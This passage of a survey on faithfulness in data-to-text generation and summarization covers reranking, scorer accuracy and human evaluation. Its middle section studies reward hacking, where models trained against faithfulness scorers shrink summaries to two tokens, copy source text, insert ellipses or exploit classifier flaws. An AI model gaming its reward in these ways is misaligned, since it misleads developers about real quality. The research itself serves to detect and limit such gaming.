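Their method, SEA-GUIDE, uses the first two patterns to mark slots as mentioned. If the third pattern suggests that a slot is still missing, SEA-GUIDE removes the slot's mark if it was based on a paraphrase, but keeps it if it was based on exact copying. The reranker then returns the candidate with the fewest apparent errors and breaks ties by length-adjusted probability. This requires no extra training or handwritten rules.

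The table gives slot error rates for the smallest T5 model with ten beams. MultiWOZ contains dialogues about several topics, including hotels and trains. The last column gives the rates after reranking with a rule-based checker that took the researchers dozens of hours to write.

| Dataset | Greedy | Beam search | Attention reranking | Rule-based reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViGGO | 1.65% | 0.95% | 0.49% | 0.24% |
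| E2E | 1.60% | 2.85% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| MultiWOZ | 1.15% | 1.06% | 0.60% | 0.41% |

Attention reranking cut the error rate of beam search by about half on ViGGO, by more than 40 percent on MultiWOZ, and almost to zero on E2E. On E2E, beam search alone made more errors than greedy decoding, perhaps because it favors short outputs, which are more likely to omit a slot.

The rule-based checker used for reranking in the last column also measured the errors, which gives that method an unfair advantage. The attention method does not have this advantage because it selects candidates without those rules. To validate the measure, two people checked the errors that the rules had flagged in a sample of outputs and confirmed 95 to 100 percent of them, depending on the dataset. They did not rate the reranked texts.

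SEA-GUIDE occasionally fails on yes-or-no slots because the model's attention to their values is often weak. In one ViGGO example, it missed an error where the data lists a Linux version of the game *RollerCoaster Tycoon* but the text states that there isn't one. SEA-GUIDE also can't detect arbitrary hallucinations, since there is no reason to expect invented content to be reflected in the model's attention to the input.

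### Reranking unfinished candidates

All these rerankers score only complete candidates. *Incremental Beam Manipulation for Natural Language Generation* (Hargreaves, Vlachos and Emerson, 2021) measured how often beam search has discarded the human-written references by then. With Dušek and Jurčíček's generator and a beam size of three, the final beam contained a reference for only 60 of 547 E2E inputs, or 11 percent. For more than half of the inputs, every partial text that could have become a reference had dropped out of the beam within the first six tokens.

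That figure overstates the problem, because a candidate can be correct without matching a reference word for word. It does show how early the search narrows. The remedy resembles lookahead in summarization:

1. Extend each partial text by one token, as beam search normally does.
2. At a few chosen points (tokens 5, 10, 15 and 20 on E2E), complete each partial text greedily.
3. Score the completions with a ranking model, and move the lowest-scoring quarter to the bottom.
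4. Keep the best partial texts, discard the completions and continue.

The final beam then contained a reference for 100 of the 547 inputs, or 18 percent. The ranking model had learned to predict which completions would have the lowest BLEU scores, so it rewards similarity to references and not faithfulness as such. These are the BLEU scores on the test sets, with the number of beams chosen on separate data:

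| Method | E2E | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 64.78 | 42.10 |
| Reranking finished candidates | 65.67 | 47.93 |
| Length-adjusted beam search | 66.47 | 47.11 |
| Reranking unfinished candidates | 66.71 | 47.92 |

Reranking during the search worked better than reranking at the end on E2E and equally well on WebNLG. On E2E, correcting for the bias toward short texts worked nearly as well as reranking during the search and was much simpler.

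Two of the researchers compared the new outputs with those of length-adjusted beam search, without knowing which was which. They judged the two equally fluent in 76 percent of 50 cases and found no significant difference in hallucinations or repetitions. They ignored omissions because the human-written texts in E2E often leave facts out. Their evaluation therefore can't show whether the method reduced omissions, which are usually the main error in this task.

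### Candidates from large language models

Ramirez, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Generation of Dialogue Acts for Dialogue Systems*, applied reranking to large language models that had seen at most ten examples in the prompt. They wanted sentences with both the right facts and the right purpose, since the same facts about a video game can serve to inform, recommend or give an opinion. Their rankers combine four quantities:

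- the probability that the sentence expresses the right act, from a trained classifier
- slot accuracy, which is 1 minus the slot error rate
- word overlap with the values in the input
- the probability of the sentence under GPT-2, as a measure of fluency

One ranker multiplies the four scores. Another applies them in order, keeping candidates with the right dialogue act, then those with the highest slot accuracy, then those with the most overlap, and choosing the most fluent of those left. With the model Jurassic-1, multiplying the scores produced sentences with the right act and no slot errors for 78.3 percent of ViGGO inputs, compared with 85.6 percent when the scores were applied in order. The difference was larger for laptop descriptions, at 57.3 against 81.0 percent.

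This is probably because one missing slot lowers the product only a little. A candidate with four of five slots has a slot accuracy of 0.8, so a complete candidate gains only a factor of 1.25. Sentence probabilities can easily differ a thousandfold, so a fluent but incomplete sentence can score higher than a complete one. The ordered ranker prevents this, much as a reward that requires faithfulness does in training.

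Across the ViGGO experiments, average slot accuracy rose from 65.3 percent before ranking to 86.8 percent after it, and the share of sentences with the correct dialogue act rose from 62.1 to 91.0 percent. The same tools ranked and evaluated the sentences, but two experts also examined 100 reranked ChatGPT outputs and found no errors. The averages include weak prompts, so they don't show how much ranking added for a model as strong as ChatGPT.

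The slot-checking rules often missed invented details, so three annotators looked for these separately in 360 sentences per ranker. Adding word overlap to the product reduced hallucinations from 34 to 19. Ranking by word overlap alone left only 14, but just 44.2 percent of the sentences it chose had the right act and no slot errors. Overall, the researchers found no significant difference between rankers with and without word overlap.

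### What is left for a reranker to fix in 2026

Recent work on data-to-text generation mostly compares models without reranking. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, gave four recent models three examples in the prompt and took a single output for each input. They compared the models with a T5 model they had fine-tuned for the task. One author then checked the outputs of T5 and Nemotron-3-Ultra for the same 110 WebNLG inputs, and a second reviewed the disputed cases.

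| Outputs with this error, out of 110 | T5 | Nemotron-3-Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong relation, or a corrupted name or value | 10 | 0 |
| Plausible addition without support | 3 | 9 |
| At least one missing fact | 11 | 1 |

The overall share of unfaithful outputs did not differ significantly, but the errors were of different kinds. Most of the rerankers in this section target missing and wrong facts, and Nemotron made almost no such errors. Its remaining problem was unsupported additions, which are the hardest errors for a checker to detect. Two LLM judges caught most of T5's errors in the first and last rows but flagged only one of the 12 outputs with unsupported additions.

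These figures suggest that reranking Nemotron's outputs with either judge would help little. DeepSeek, one of the judges, flagged six of the 110 outputs as unfaithful, but only one of them was. A reranker that relied on these judgments would have replaced five good outputs and kept eight of the nine bad ones. The sample is small and includes only one prompted model, and Priyanka and colleagues did not test reranking itself, so a better judge or a more varied pool might still help.

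Longer inputs may also give rerankers more errors to fix. DeepSeek found missing facts in 3 percent of T5's outputs for inputs with one or two facts, and in 27 percent for inputs with four or more. The prompted models' errors increased much more slowly with input length, but none of the WebNLG inputs had more than seven facts.

A different judging prompt might catch more of the additions. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) has a judge mark each faulty phrase, with separate labels for facts that contradict the data and facts the data can't confirm. One of the prompt's examples marks the word "popular", the kind of harmless-looking addition the judges in the other study missed.

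A language model's output still needs checking after the model is fine-tuned on the task. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) found that fine-tuning on ToTTo, a dataset of Wikipedia tables, improved BLEU and ROUGE-L without necessarily reducing factual errors. The references may partly explain this. *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024), which covered five data-to-text datasets, found that models were typically less consistent when the references departed from the data, as they often do in XSum.

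A checker can also help correct a text instead of choosing among candidates. *XQDT* (2026) passes a verifier's list of apparent errors back to a language model, along with the data and the previous text. It prompts the model to check each reported error against the data, make the smallest change that fixes it, and leave correct text alone. In the Luigi's example, a reranker with only the second and third candidates could at best return the one that omits families, but a revision could add the missing fact.

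## How does optimization exploit the errors of a scorer?

Suppose 30 percent of a summarizer's outputs are faithful, and a scorer passes 90 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest. Out of 100 outputs, 27 faithful and 21 unfaithful ones pass, so 56 percent of those that pass are faithful. Keeping only these outputs nearly doubles the share that are faithful, even though the scorer makes many mistakes.

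Now suppose training shifts the unfaithful outputs toward kinds of error that the scorer passes 60 percent of the time:

| Out of 100 outputs | Faithful, pass | Unfaithful, pass | Pass rate | Faithful share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27 | 21 | 48% | 56% |
| After training | 27 | 42 | 69% | 39% |

The pass rate rises by 21 points, but the summarizer is no more faithful. This is reward hacking, raising the reward without improving the property it should measure. The 21 bad outputs in the first row are ordinary scorer error. The 21 extra ones in the second row come from optimization, and testing the scorer on the original outputs would not have predicted them.

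### Shorter and vaguer summaries

Leaving out a claim rarely makes a summary less faithful, so a model can easily raise its score by writing shorter summaries. Roit and colleagues applied their entailment reward with the same settings to three sizes of T5, and all three reached a far higher entailment rate than with standard training. The two larger models, with 770 million and 11 billion parameters, kept nearly the same summary length. The smallest, with 220 million, cut its summaries to about half the length of the references.

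The researchers suggest two explanations. The first is that a larger model may be better able to satisfy the reward and the KL penalty together. The second is that the penalty compares each model with a starting model of the same size, and a larger starting model may give uninformative summaries lower probabilities, which increases the penalty for producing them. If the second explanation is right, the effectiveness of a KL penalty is limited by how well the starting model's probabilities reflect what a summary looks like.

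*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) reports a more extreme collapse. The task was to write a summary that every article in a group supports, and the reward came from a classifier trained on human faithfulness labels. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, but after reinforcement learning, more than 90 percent of the generated summaries had two tokens or fewer. Pang and colleagues concede that the articles may technically entail such fragments. The classifier was therefore not necessarily wrong, but its reward gave the model no incentive to write more.

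Summaries can also become vague. In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), training on XSum with an entailment reward quickly made summaries shorter and removed many of their numbers. For Reddit posts, a reward learned from human preferences instead doubled the length of summaries and made them copy more from the posts.

Rewarding coverage directly counteracts brevity, as it did in the clinical notes of Jhaveri and colleagues and the rubric experiments of Wang and colleagues. *TrueBrief* averages faithfulness and completeness when it compares models, because its faithfulness score falls as summaries get longer. Rewarding content can also lead models to pad summaries by repeating the words that earn the reward. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, two researchers read 200 summaries from models rewarded for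 topic overlap and found no such repetition, which they attribute partly to a length penalty.

### Copying and familiar wording

Copying is another easy route, since a source almost always supports a sentence taken from it. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied this in long answers to questions based on retrieved passages. Their reward is the share of sentences that the passages support. Let $\rho$ be the share of copied sentences, and let $s_c$ and $s_a$ be the support rates of copied sentences and of sentences the model writes itself. The reward is then

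$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

If $s_a$ is 0.85 and $s_c$ is 0.96, raising $\rho$ from 0.4 to 0.7 adds 0.033 to the reward, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before. In a set of human-labeled answers, 12.2 percent of the sentences that models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9 percent of the copied sentences.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on the question-answering dataset ASQA. An empty sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The last column shows how often the expected facts appear word for word.

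| Training | Reward | Copied words | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the reward alone, the model copied a few words and stopped. The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled. The copy penalty reduced copying, but the model then declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions.

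Pham and colleagues had more success when they gave a sentence credit only if the passages supported it, the question alone didn't, and the model hadn't copied it. Training compared each sentence with all the others in the group of sampled answers, so a copied sentence gained nothing from being in a good answer. Across four models and five datasets, the error rate of the models' own sentences fell by a median of 38 percent, and the number of supported ones rose by 46 percent. Human annotators who checked one model's answers found 24.8 percent of the sentences unsupported, down from 33.2 percent. As a side effect, the model refuses less often, even when the passages don't contain the answer.

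That study did not include summaries, and its method would need some changes to work on them. A summary usually has no question that could be used to detect empty sentences, and a well-chosen copied sentence can be a good part of a summary.

Scorers can also favor the source's wording even when a summary copies no whole sentences. The 2019 reranking experiment showed one result of this, a house "built for inspection". Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five newer scorers on 11 datasets and found that they were still biased against heavily paraphrased outputs and outputs that draw on distant parts of the source. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) looked for word pairs that are common in high-scoring summaries, and showed that adding a phrase with no content, such as "the document discusses", can inflate a score. A model trained with policy gradients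 could produce such a phrase by chance, and training could then reinforce it until it appears in every summary.

### Plausible background knowledge

The errors left in Roit and colleagues' most faithful model are harder to spot. Human raters rejected 39 of 100 of its summaries. Of these, 28 had a small invented detail, usually a name, number, place or role, and the reward model had accepted most of them. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without a job title, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. The researchers suspect that the entailment model relied on information from its training instead of the article. Of the other 11 summaries, five contradicted the article and five contained larger inventions.

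Did training make such errors more common? The published figures allow a rough estimate. The reward model accepted 64 percent of summaries after standard training and 95 percent after reinforcement learning, while raters found 27 and 57 percent fully supported. If the reward model accepts everything that raters accept, 100 summaries divide up as follows:

| Training | Faithful | Unfaithful, accepted | Unfaithful, rejected |
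|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27 | 37 | 36 |
| Entailment reward | 57 | 38 | 5 |

On this estimate, training removed most of the errors that the reward model could detect and left the number of undetected errors roughly unchanged. That is an improvement, and a much better result than the second row of the opening example. But the reward model now accepts almost nine in ten of the remaining unfaithful summaries, up from about half before training, so it is nearly useless for checking the trained model. The estimate is crude because the raters saw only a small sample and the reward model must also reject some faithful summaries.

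Averaging several scorers can cancel some of their individual errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained five versions of T5 from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each of them five times as a reward model. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when scoring 16 Reddit summaries, two models from different starting versions ranked different summaries best more than half the time. Summaries chosen by the average score of five models beat the original system's summaries 90.0 percent of the time, as judged by a larger reward model, while those chosen by a single model won 85.3 percent of the time.

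On XSum, combining entailment models helped very little. All of them gave high scores to short summaries without numbers, and averaging can't cancel an error that every scorer makes. Errors from background knowledge are probably shared too, since language models learn from much the same text. Combining scorers with different designs and training data should work better than combining copies of one design, although metric bias in MBR decoding shows that even separately developed metrics can give high scores to the same mistakes.

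### How a 99 percent accurate reward can fail

In summarization, it is hard to know which flaw a model has exploited. Pang and colleagues therefore used Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. The model received the first part of a correct grid and had to fill in the rest. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the full grid was valid. The researchers planted a different flaw in the classifier's training data in each experiment.

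| Flaw in the classifier's training data | Accuracy on similar test data | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of the examples are invalid grids labeled valid, all ending in 7 | 99.3% | About 85% of grids end in 7, and fewer than 15% are valid |
| Almost every invalid grid repeats a number in the last nine cells | 99.9% | Most grids avoid the repetition, and 93% of those are invalid |
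| Every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | Fewer than 10% are valid |

The average reward in the first and third experiments rose above 0.8, which should have meant that more than 80 percent of the grids were valid. Standard training on the first experiment's positive examples, including the mislabeled ones, produced 74.7 percent valid grids. A flaw in one of every 2,000 examples hardly affects a model that imitates the data, but reinforcement learning can make it the model's usual output.

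The third experiment most resembles what happens with summaries. The classifier wrongly accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids with endings it had never seen. A scorer such as FactCC, trained on errors made by simple rules, may be similarly unreliable on errors that those rules don't produce.

The same thing happened in Chinese-to-English translation with a reward learned from human annotations. Experts had marked the errors in a set of translations, and a reward model learned to predict which words were correct. Ellipses were almost never part of an error, so the reward for writing one was close to the maximum. During training, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters, despite a KL penalty. BLEU never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for standard training. In another run, the translation model favored the word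 "conduct" and used it in sentences where it made no sense. Pang and colleagues suspect that banning such words would only lead the model to favor others.

They consider it more effective to repeatedly collect human labels for the trained model's new outputs and retrain the scorer on them. This corrects the errors that the model has learned to exploit, but it gives up the main advantage of an automatic scorer, since people have to read new summaries after every round.

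### When more optimization starts to hurt

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines how far a developer can optimize a language model against a scorer before true quality declines. Asking people after every training step would cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters as a stand-in for human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to label pairs of outputs, then trained much smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. The task was to follow general instructions, not to summarize.

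The gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed these curves for best-of-N selection and for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the damage that grows with distance. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Gao and colleagues chose this curve's form using up to 1,000 candidates, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

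For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. Ten candidates give a $d$ of about 1.2, 1,000 give 2.4, and 60,000 give 3.2. Reranking ten summaries therefore optimizes only mildly against a scorer, and going much further takes a huge number of candidates. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model to achieve the same gain. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak. In practice, reinforcement learning is dangerous because training can easily continue past that peak.

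Ordinary noise can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with a mean of 0. An output with proxy score $s$ then has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the score is real, so a higher score still means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mostly to outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data, where the score tracks quality less well or not at all.

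Larger proxies and more training data both delayed the damage, but data helps slowly. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimization brings no reliable benefit. Even squaring the number of comparisons raises the limit by only about 41 percent. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, fit the formula closely. An entailment scorer learns from labeled text pairs instead of comparisons, so the exact formula may not apply to it.

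Preference optimization has the same problem even though it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also describes how win rates, as judged by GPT-4, change with distance from the starting model. Correcting for length changed the results but did not prevent overoptimization.

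In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier and did not give a better model at any given distance, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. Retraining the reward model looks more promising in theory. If a run of total length $d$ is split into $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model, their formula predicts an additional gain of $\beta d \log k$. They did not test this prediction, and retraining would not reduce ordinary noise.

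Stopping early requires a measure that shows when the peak has passed. A held-out scorer can provide one only if it was trained on different data from the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their models with a larger reward model trained on the same data and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more reward hacking, so a developer who relied on the larger reward model would have stopped too late.

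Simple counts are a useful addition because they don't depend on a scorer. Pham and colleagues flagged a model if its rate of copying, empty sentences or refusals rose more than three points above the original model's, or if its answers fell below 85 percent of the original length. Such counts would have exposed the two-token summaries immediately, but they can't detect invented details such as a nonexistent ambassador.

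### How accurate current scorers are

The usual benchmarks test scorers on ordinary summaries, not on summaries from a model trained against them, so they probably overstate how accurate the scorers would be in training. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 660 harder cases, mostly summaries on which popular scorers disagreed, written by ten language models, and had experts mark the errors. The 12 scorers they tested had balanced accuracies of 45 to 58 percent, at best little better than guessing. These figures don't describe typical performance, because the summaries were selected mainly for disagreement among scorers.

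Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. The experts labeled an addition "benign" if the source didn't support it but common knowledge did. The benchmark counts a summary as faithful if a benign addition is its worst fault, which was true of 21 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared scorers on four datasets, leaving out FaithBench's benign and questionable cases. AggreFact contains summaries by older systems such as BART, and the other three contain summaries by large language models. The table gives each scorer's balanced accuracy, in percent, when it judges a whole summary at once.

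| Scorer | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 58.3 |
| MiniCheck, 7B version | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |

AlignScore does much worse on summaries by language models than on older summaries, which is a reason for caution about the many studies that use it as their held-out scorer. The results of Ri and colleagues suggest that it can still be useful for ranking.

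The same study raised o3-mini's accuracy on FaithBench to 84.0 percent by showing it nine other summaries of the same article, with their errors marked by people. This judge passed 87 percent of the faithful summaries and 19 percent of the unfaithful ones. In the opening example, it would raise the faithful share from 30 to 67 percent. But new training articles lack these annotations, so the method is better suited to a fixed benchmark than to a reward.

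More recent judges have scored higher, but on older summaries. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of news summaries. On QAGS-C, where about half the summaries contain errors, the two models agreed with the human labels in 86 and 88 percent of cases. On SummEval they agreed in 89 and 87 percent, but labeling every summary faithful would give 82 percent agreement.

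Some apparent mistakes were errors in the labels. When both models disagreed with a label, two human adjudicators judged the models correct in 71 percent of cases on QAGS-C and 87 percent on SummEval. The adjudicators had read the models' explanations first, which may have influenced them.

A scorer's accuracy also depends on the subject of the text. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) compared 14 metrics on seven datasets and found that scorers built to check consistency work well on news but fail to generalize to specialized fields.

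Errors on single sentences add up over a whole summary. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared LLM judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14 percent of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29 percent. If a judge wrongly rejected one faithful sentence in ten, independently each time, an all-or-nothing reward would give no credit to 41 percent of faithful five-sentence summaries.

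## Do human readers confirm the gains?

Most scorers give higher scores to short or copied summaries, so two of them can both show a gain that a reader of the article wouldn't see. People can check a summary's statements directly, but their time is expensive, and in the main studies they read at most 200 summaries per system and dataset. A human test can therefore miss a real gain, and its result can also depend on the optimized score in ways that are easy to overlook.

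### How independent is the test?

| Evaluated by | Example | What else could improve the result |
|---|---|---|
| The optimized scorer | The entailment model that Roit and colleagues used as a reward | Any error of that scorer |
| A similar scorer | QAGS, after Nan and colleagues trained with QUALS, an approximation of it | Errors of the shared design, such as badly worded questions |
| A different kind of scorer | Q², a QA-based score, after training with the entailment reward | Errors that most scorers share, such as a preference for copied text |
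| People | Yes-or-no ratings of each summary | Errors that raters overlook, or instructions that favor one system |

Human ratings are not always fully independent of the reward. Gunasekara and colleagues trained with a reward that compares each summary with the reference. Following the QAGS study, they also showed raters the reference, in brackets before the article. A detail that appears only in the reference, such as "Cambridge" in the bridge example, can then raise both the reward and the human rating.

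Wan and colleagues highlighted the article sentences most related to the summary and hid the least related ones. This saves raters time, but they could miss support for the summary in a hidden sentence.

### What the raters decided

| Study | Summaries per system | Raters per summary | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roit and colleagues | 100 | 3 trained workers | Fully supported: yes or no |
| Wan and colleagues | 200 per dataset | 3 crowdworkers who had passed a test | One to three stars |
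| Gunasekara and colleagues | 30 per dataset | 3 language-processing researchers | Which of two summaries is more consistent, or a tie |
| Nan and colleagues | 100 per dataset | 3 trained annotators | Which of two summaries is more factual, or a tie |
| Chern and colleagues | 100 (CNN/DailyMail), 200 (XSum) | 1 expert | Fully supported: yes or no |
| Song and colleagues | 70 | 3 crowdworkers | Whether each sentence is supported |

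Asking readers whether each summary is faithful, yes or no, gives the share of faithful summaries, but a misspelled name can count as much as an invented death. Wan and colleagues used a star rating to separate major errors from minor ones. They defined a major error as one for which a newspaper would have to print a correction, and a minor error as one that most readers wouldn't notice. Only a summary with three stars counted as free of errors.

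Pairwise choice is good at detecting small differences, but it doesn't show how many summaries are faithful, because the preferred summary may still contain one error where the other contains two.

Human ratings of faithfulness are not comparable across studies, so comparisons within a study are safer. Among XSum summaries from models with standard training and beam search, raters found 27.3 percent fully supported in one study and 43.5 percent free of errors in another. The studies used different summarizers and also gave raters different instructions. Roit and colleagues told raters to answer "no" for any slight deviation.

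### Do the raters agree with each other?

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For the star ratings, agreement was moderate, at 0.57 on XSum and 0.63 on CNN/DailyMail.

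In the study by Roit and colleagues, all three raters agreed on whether the summary was supported in 60 percent of the examples. The raters said "yes" 35 percent of the time on average across the systems and references. If each had said "yes" at random at that rate, all three would have agreed on 32 percent of the examples. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa-like score of about 0.4.

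Nan and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, of only 0.14 on XSum and 0.24 on CNN/DailyMail. Most disagreements were over whether the summaries differed at all, with one rater calling a tie and another stating a preference. When the researchers counted a tie as compatible with either preference, kappa rose to 0.84 and 0.95, so raters rarely preferred opposite summaries.

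The agreement figure in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* is less informative. Three crowdworkers ranked five summaries of each article. The researchers computed the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) for every pair of workers, kept only the highest of the three, and averaged these over 50 articles to get 0.70, which they call strong agreement. But the highest of three correlations is usually positive even when the rankings are random. Random rankings of five summaries, without ties, would average about 0.35 on this measure instead of 0.

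### How large a difference can a sample detect?

Suppose raters judge $n$ summaries from each of two systems and find the shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ faithful. If the samples are independent, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

A difference smaller than this margin could easily be due to chance. The next table shows the smallest true difference that a study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting when about half of the summaries are faithful.

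| Summaries per system | Detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 30 | 36 points |
| 50 | 28 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
| 200 | 14 points |
| 1,100 | 6 points |

Testing both systems on the same articles can make a comparison more sensitive, but only if the researchers count how many verdicts changed in each direction. In Wan and colleagues' test on XSum, reranking gave 12 more error-free summaries out of 200. If it fixed 12 summaries and introduced errors into none, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If it fixed 40 and introduced errors into 28, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18 percent of the time. Falke and colleagues published such counts in 2019, but most later papers give only the totals.

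### Training with an entailment reward

The largest gain in human evaluation on XSum comes from reinforcement learning with an entailment reward. The figures below are percentages of "yes" answers over 100 articles. The weaker KL penalty is $\alpha = 0.1$ and the stronger one is $\alpha = 0.2$.

| Summaries | Fully supported | Captures the main idea | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 |
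| Standard training | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 |
| Filtered references | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| Reward, stronger KL penalty | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 |
| Reward, weaker KL penalty | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 |

Roit and colleagues give margins of error of about 5 points for each share of supported summaries. These margins treat the three ratings of each summary as separate observations, for a total of 300. People judging the same summary tend to agree, so the ratings carry less information than 300 independent observations would. If each article counts only once, the margin on the gains is 13 points. The gain with the weaker penalty is 29.3 points, which is still clearly more than chance. The gain with the stronger penalty is less certain because, at 11.7 points, it exceeds the margin only if all 300 ratings count separately, which lowers the margin to 7.5.

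More of the summaries captured the article's main idea, so they did not become faithful by leaving it out. The gain in conciseness comes partly from the rating instructions, which define a concise summary as one without details beyond the key information. Summaries from the model trained with the weaker penalty were 18 percent shorter. Raters were not asked whether a summary left out useful secondary details.

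The entailment model had accepted 31 points more summaries after training, close to the 29 points that people found. It overstated the share of faithful summaries by 37 points before training and 38 after, so in this comparison its error hardly affected the gain. The other two methods show that this isn't a general rule:

| Gain over standard training, in points | Entailment model | Q² | People |
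|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered references | 10.6 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Reward, stronger KL penalty | 19.2 | 7.3 | 11.7 |
| Reward, weaker KL penalty | 30.7 | 13.8 | 29.3 |

For filtering, the gain measured by the entailment model was 2.6 times the gain measured by human readers. For the stronger penalty, it was 1.6 times. The gain on Q², the held-out scorer, was roughly half the human gain throughout. These ratios are rough because they come from 100 articles, but the methods rank in the same order on all three measures.

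### Reranking and lookahead

The table shows the percentage of summaries in which the majority of raters found no error, or a major one.

| Decoding | XSum, no error | XSum, major error | CNN/DailyMail, no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 32.0 | 55.0 | 81.5 |
| Greedy | 45.0 | 43.0 | 92.5 |
| Beam search | 43.5 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Beam search, composite reranking | 49.5 | 36.5 | 98.5 |
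| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5 | 31.5 | 98.5 |

On XSum, reranking improved on beam search by 6 points, which could be chance because the margin of error is 9.8 points if the samples are independent. Lookahead improved on beam search by 13 points, with a margin of 9.7, so that gain is probably real. It comes from fewer major errors, while the share of summaries with only a minor error stayed at 12 percent. Lookahead also beat reranking by 7 points, but this too could be chance.

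On CNN/DailyMail, the gain from 98.0 to 98.5 percent comes from a single summary. Beam search left almost nothing to improve, at least by these ratings, so the test can't show whether either method helps there.

Wan and colleagues also asked raters to pick the most and least informative of the five summaries. A system's score is the percentage of times raters picked it as most informative minus the percentage of times they picked it as least informative. Lookahead scored highest on both datasets, with 17.7 on XSum and 31.0 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 1.8 and 8.5 for beam search and 1.0 and −2.8 for reranking. Lookahead's scores are evidence that its lower ROUGE-L didn't mean a loss of important content. But agreement on this question was low, with an alpha of 0.32 on XSum and 0.22 on CNN/DailyMail.

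### Question-answering rewards

Gunasekara and colleagues had people compare 30 summaries per dataset for consistency with the article. The last column of the table gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if each preference were a coin flip.

| Dataset and model | Original preferred | QA-trained preferred | No preference | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
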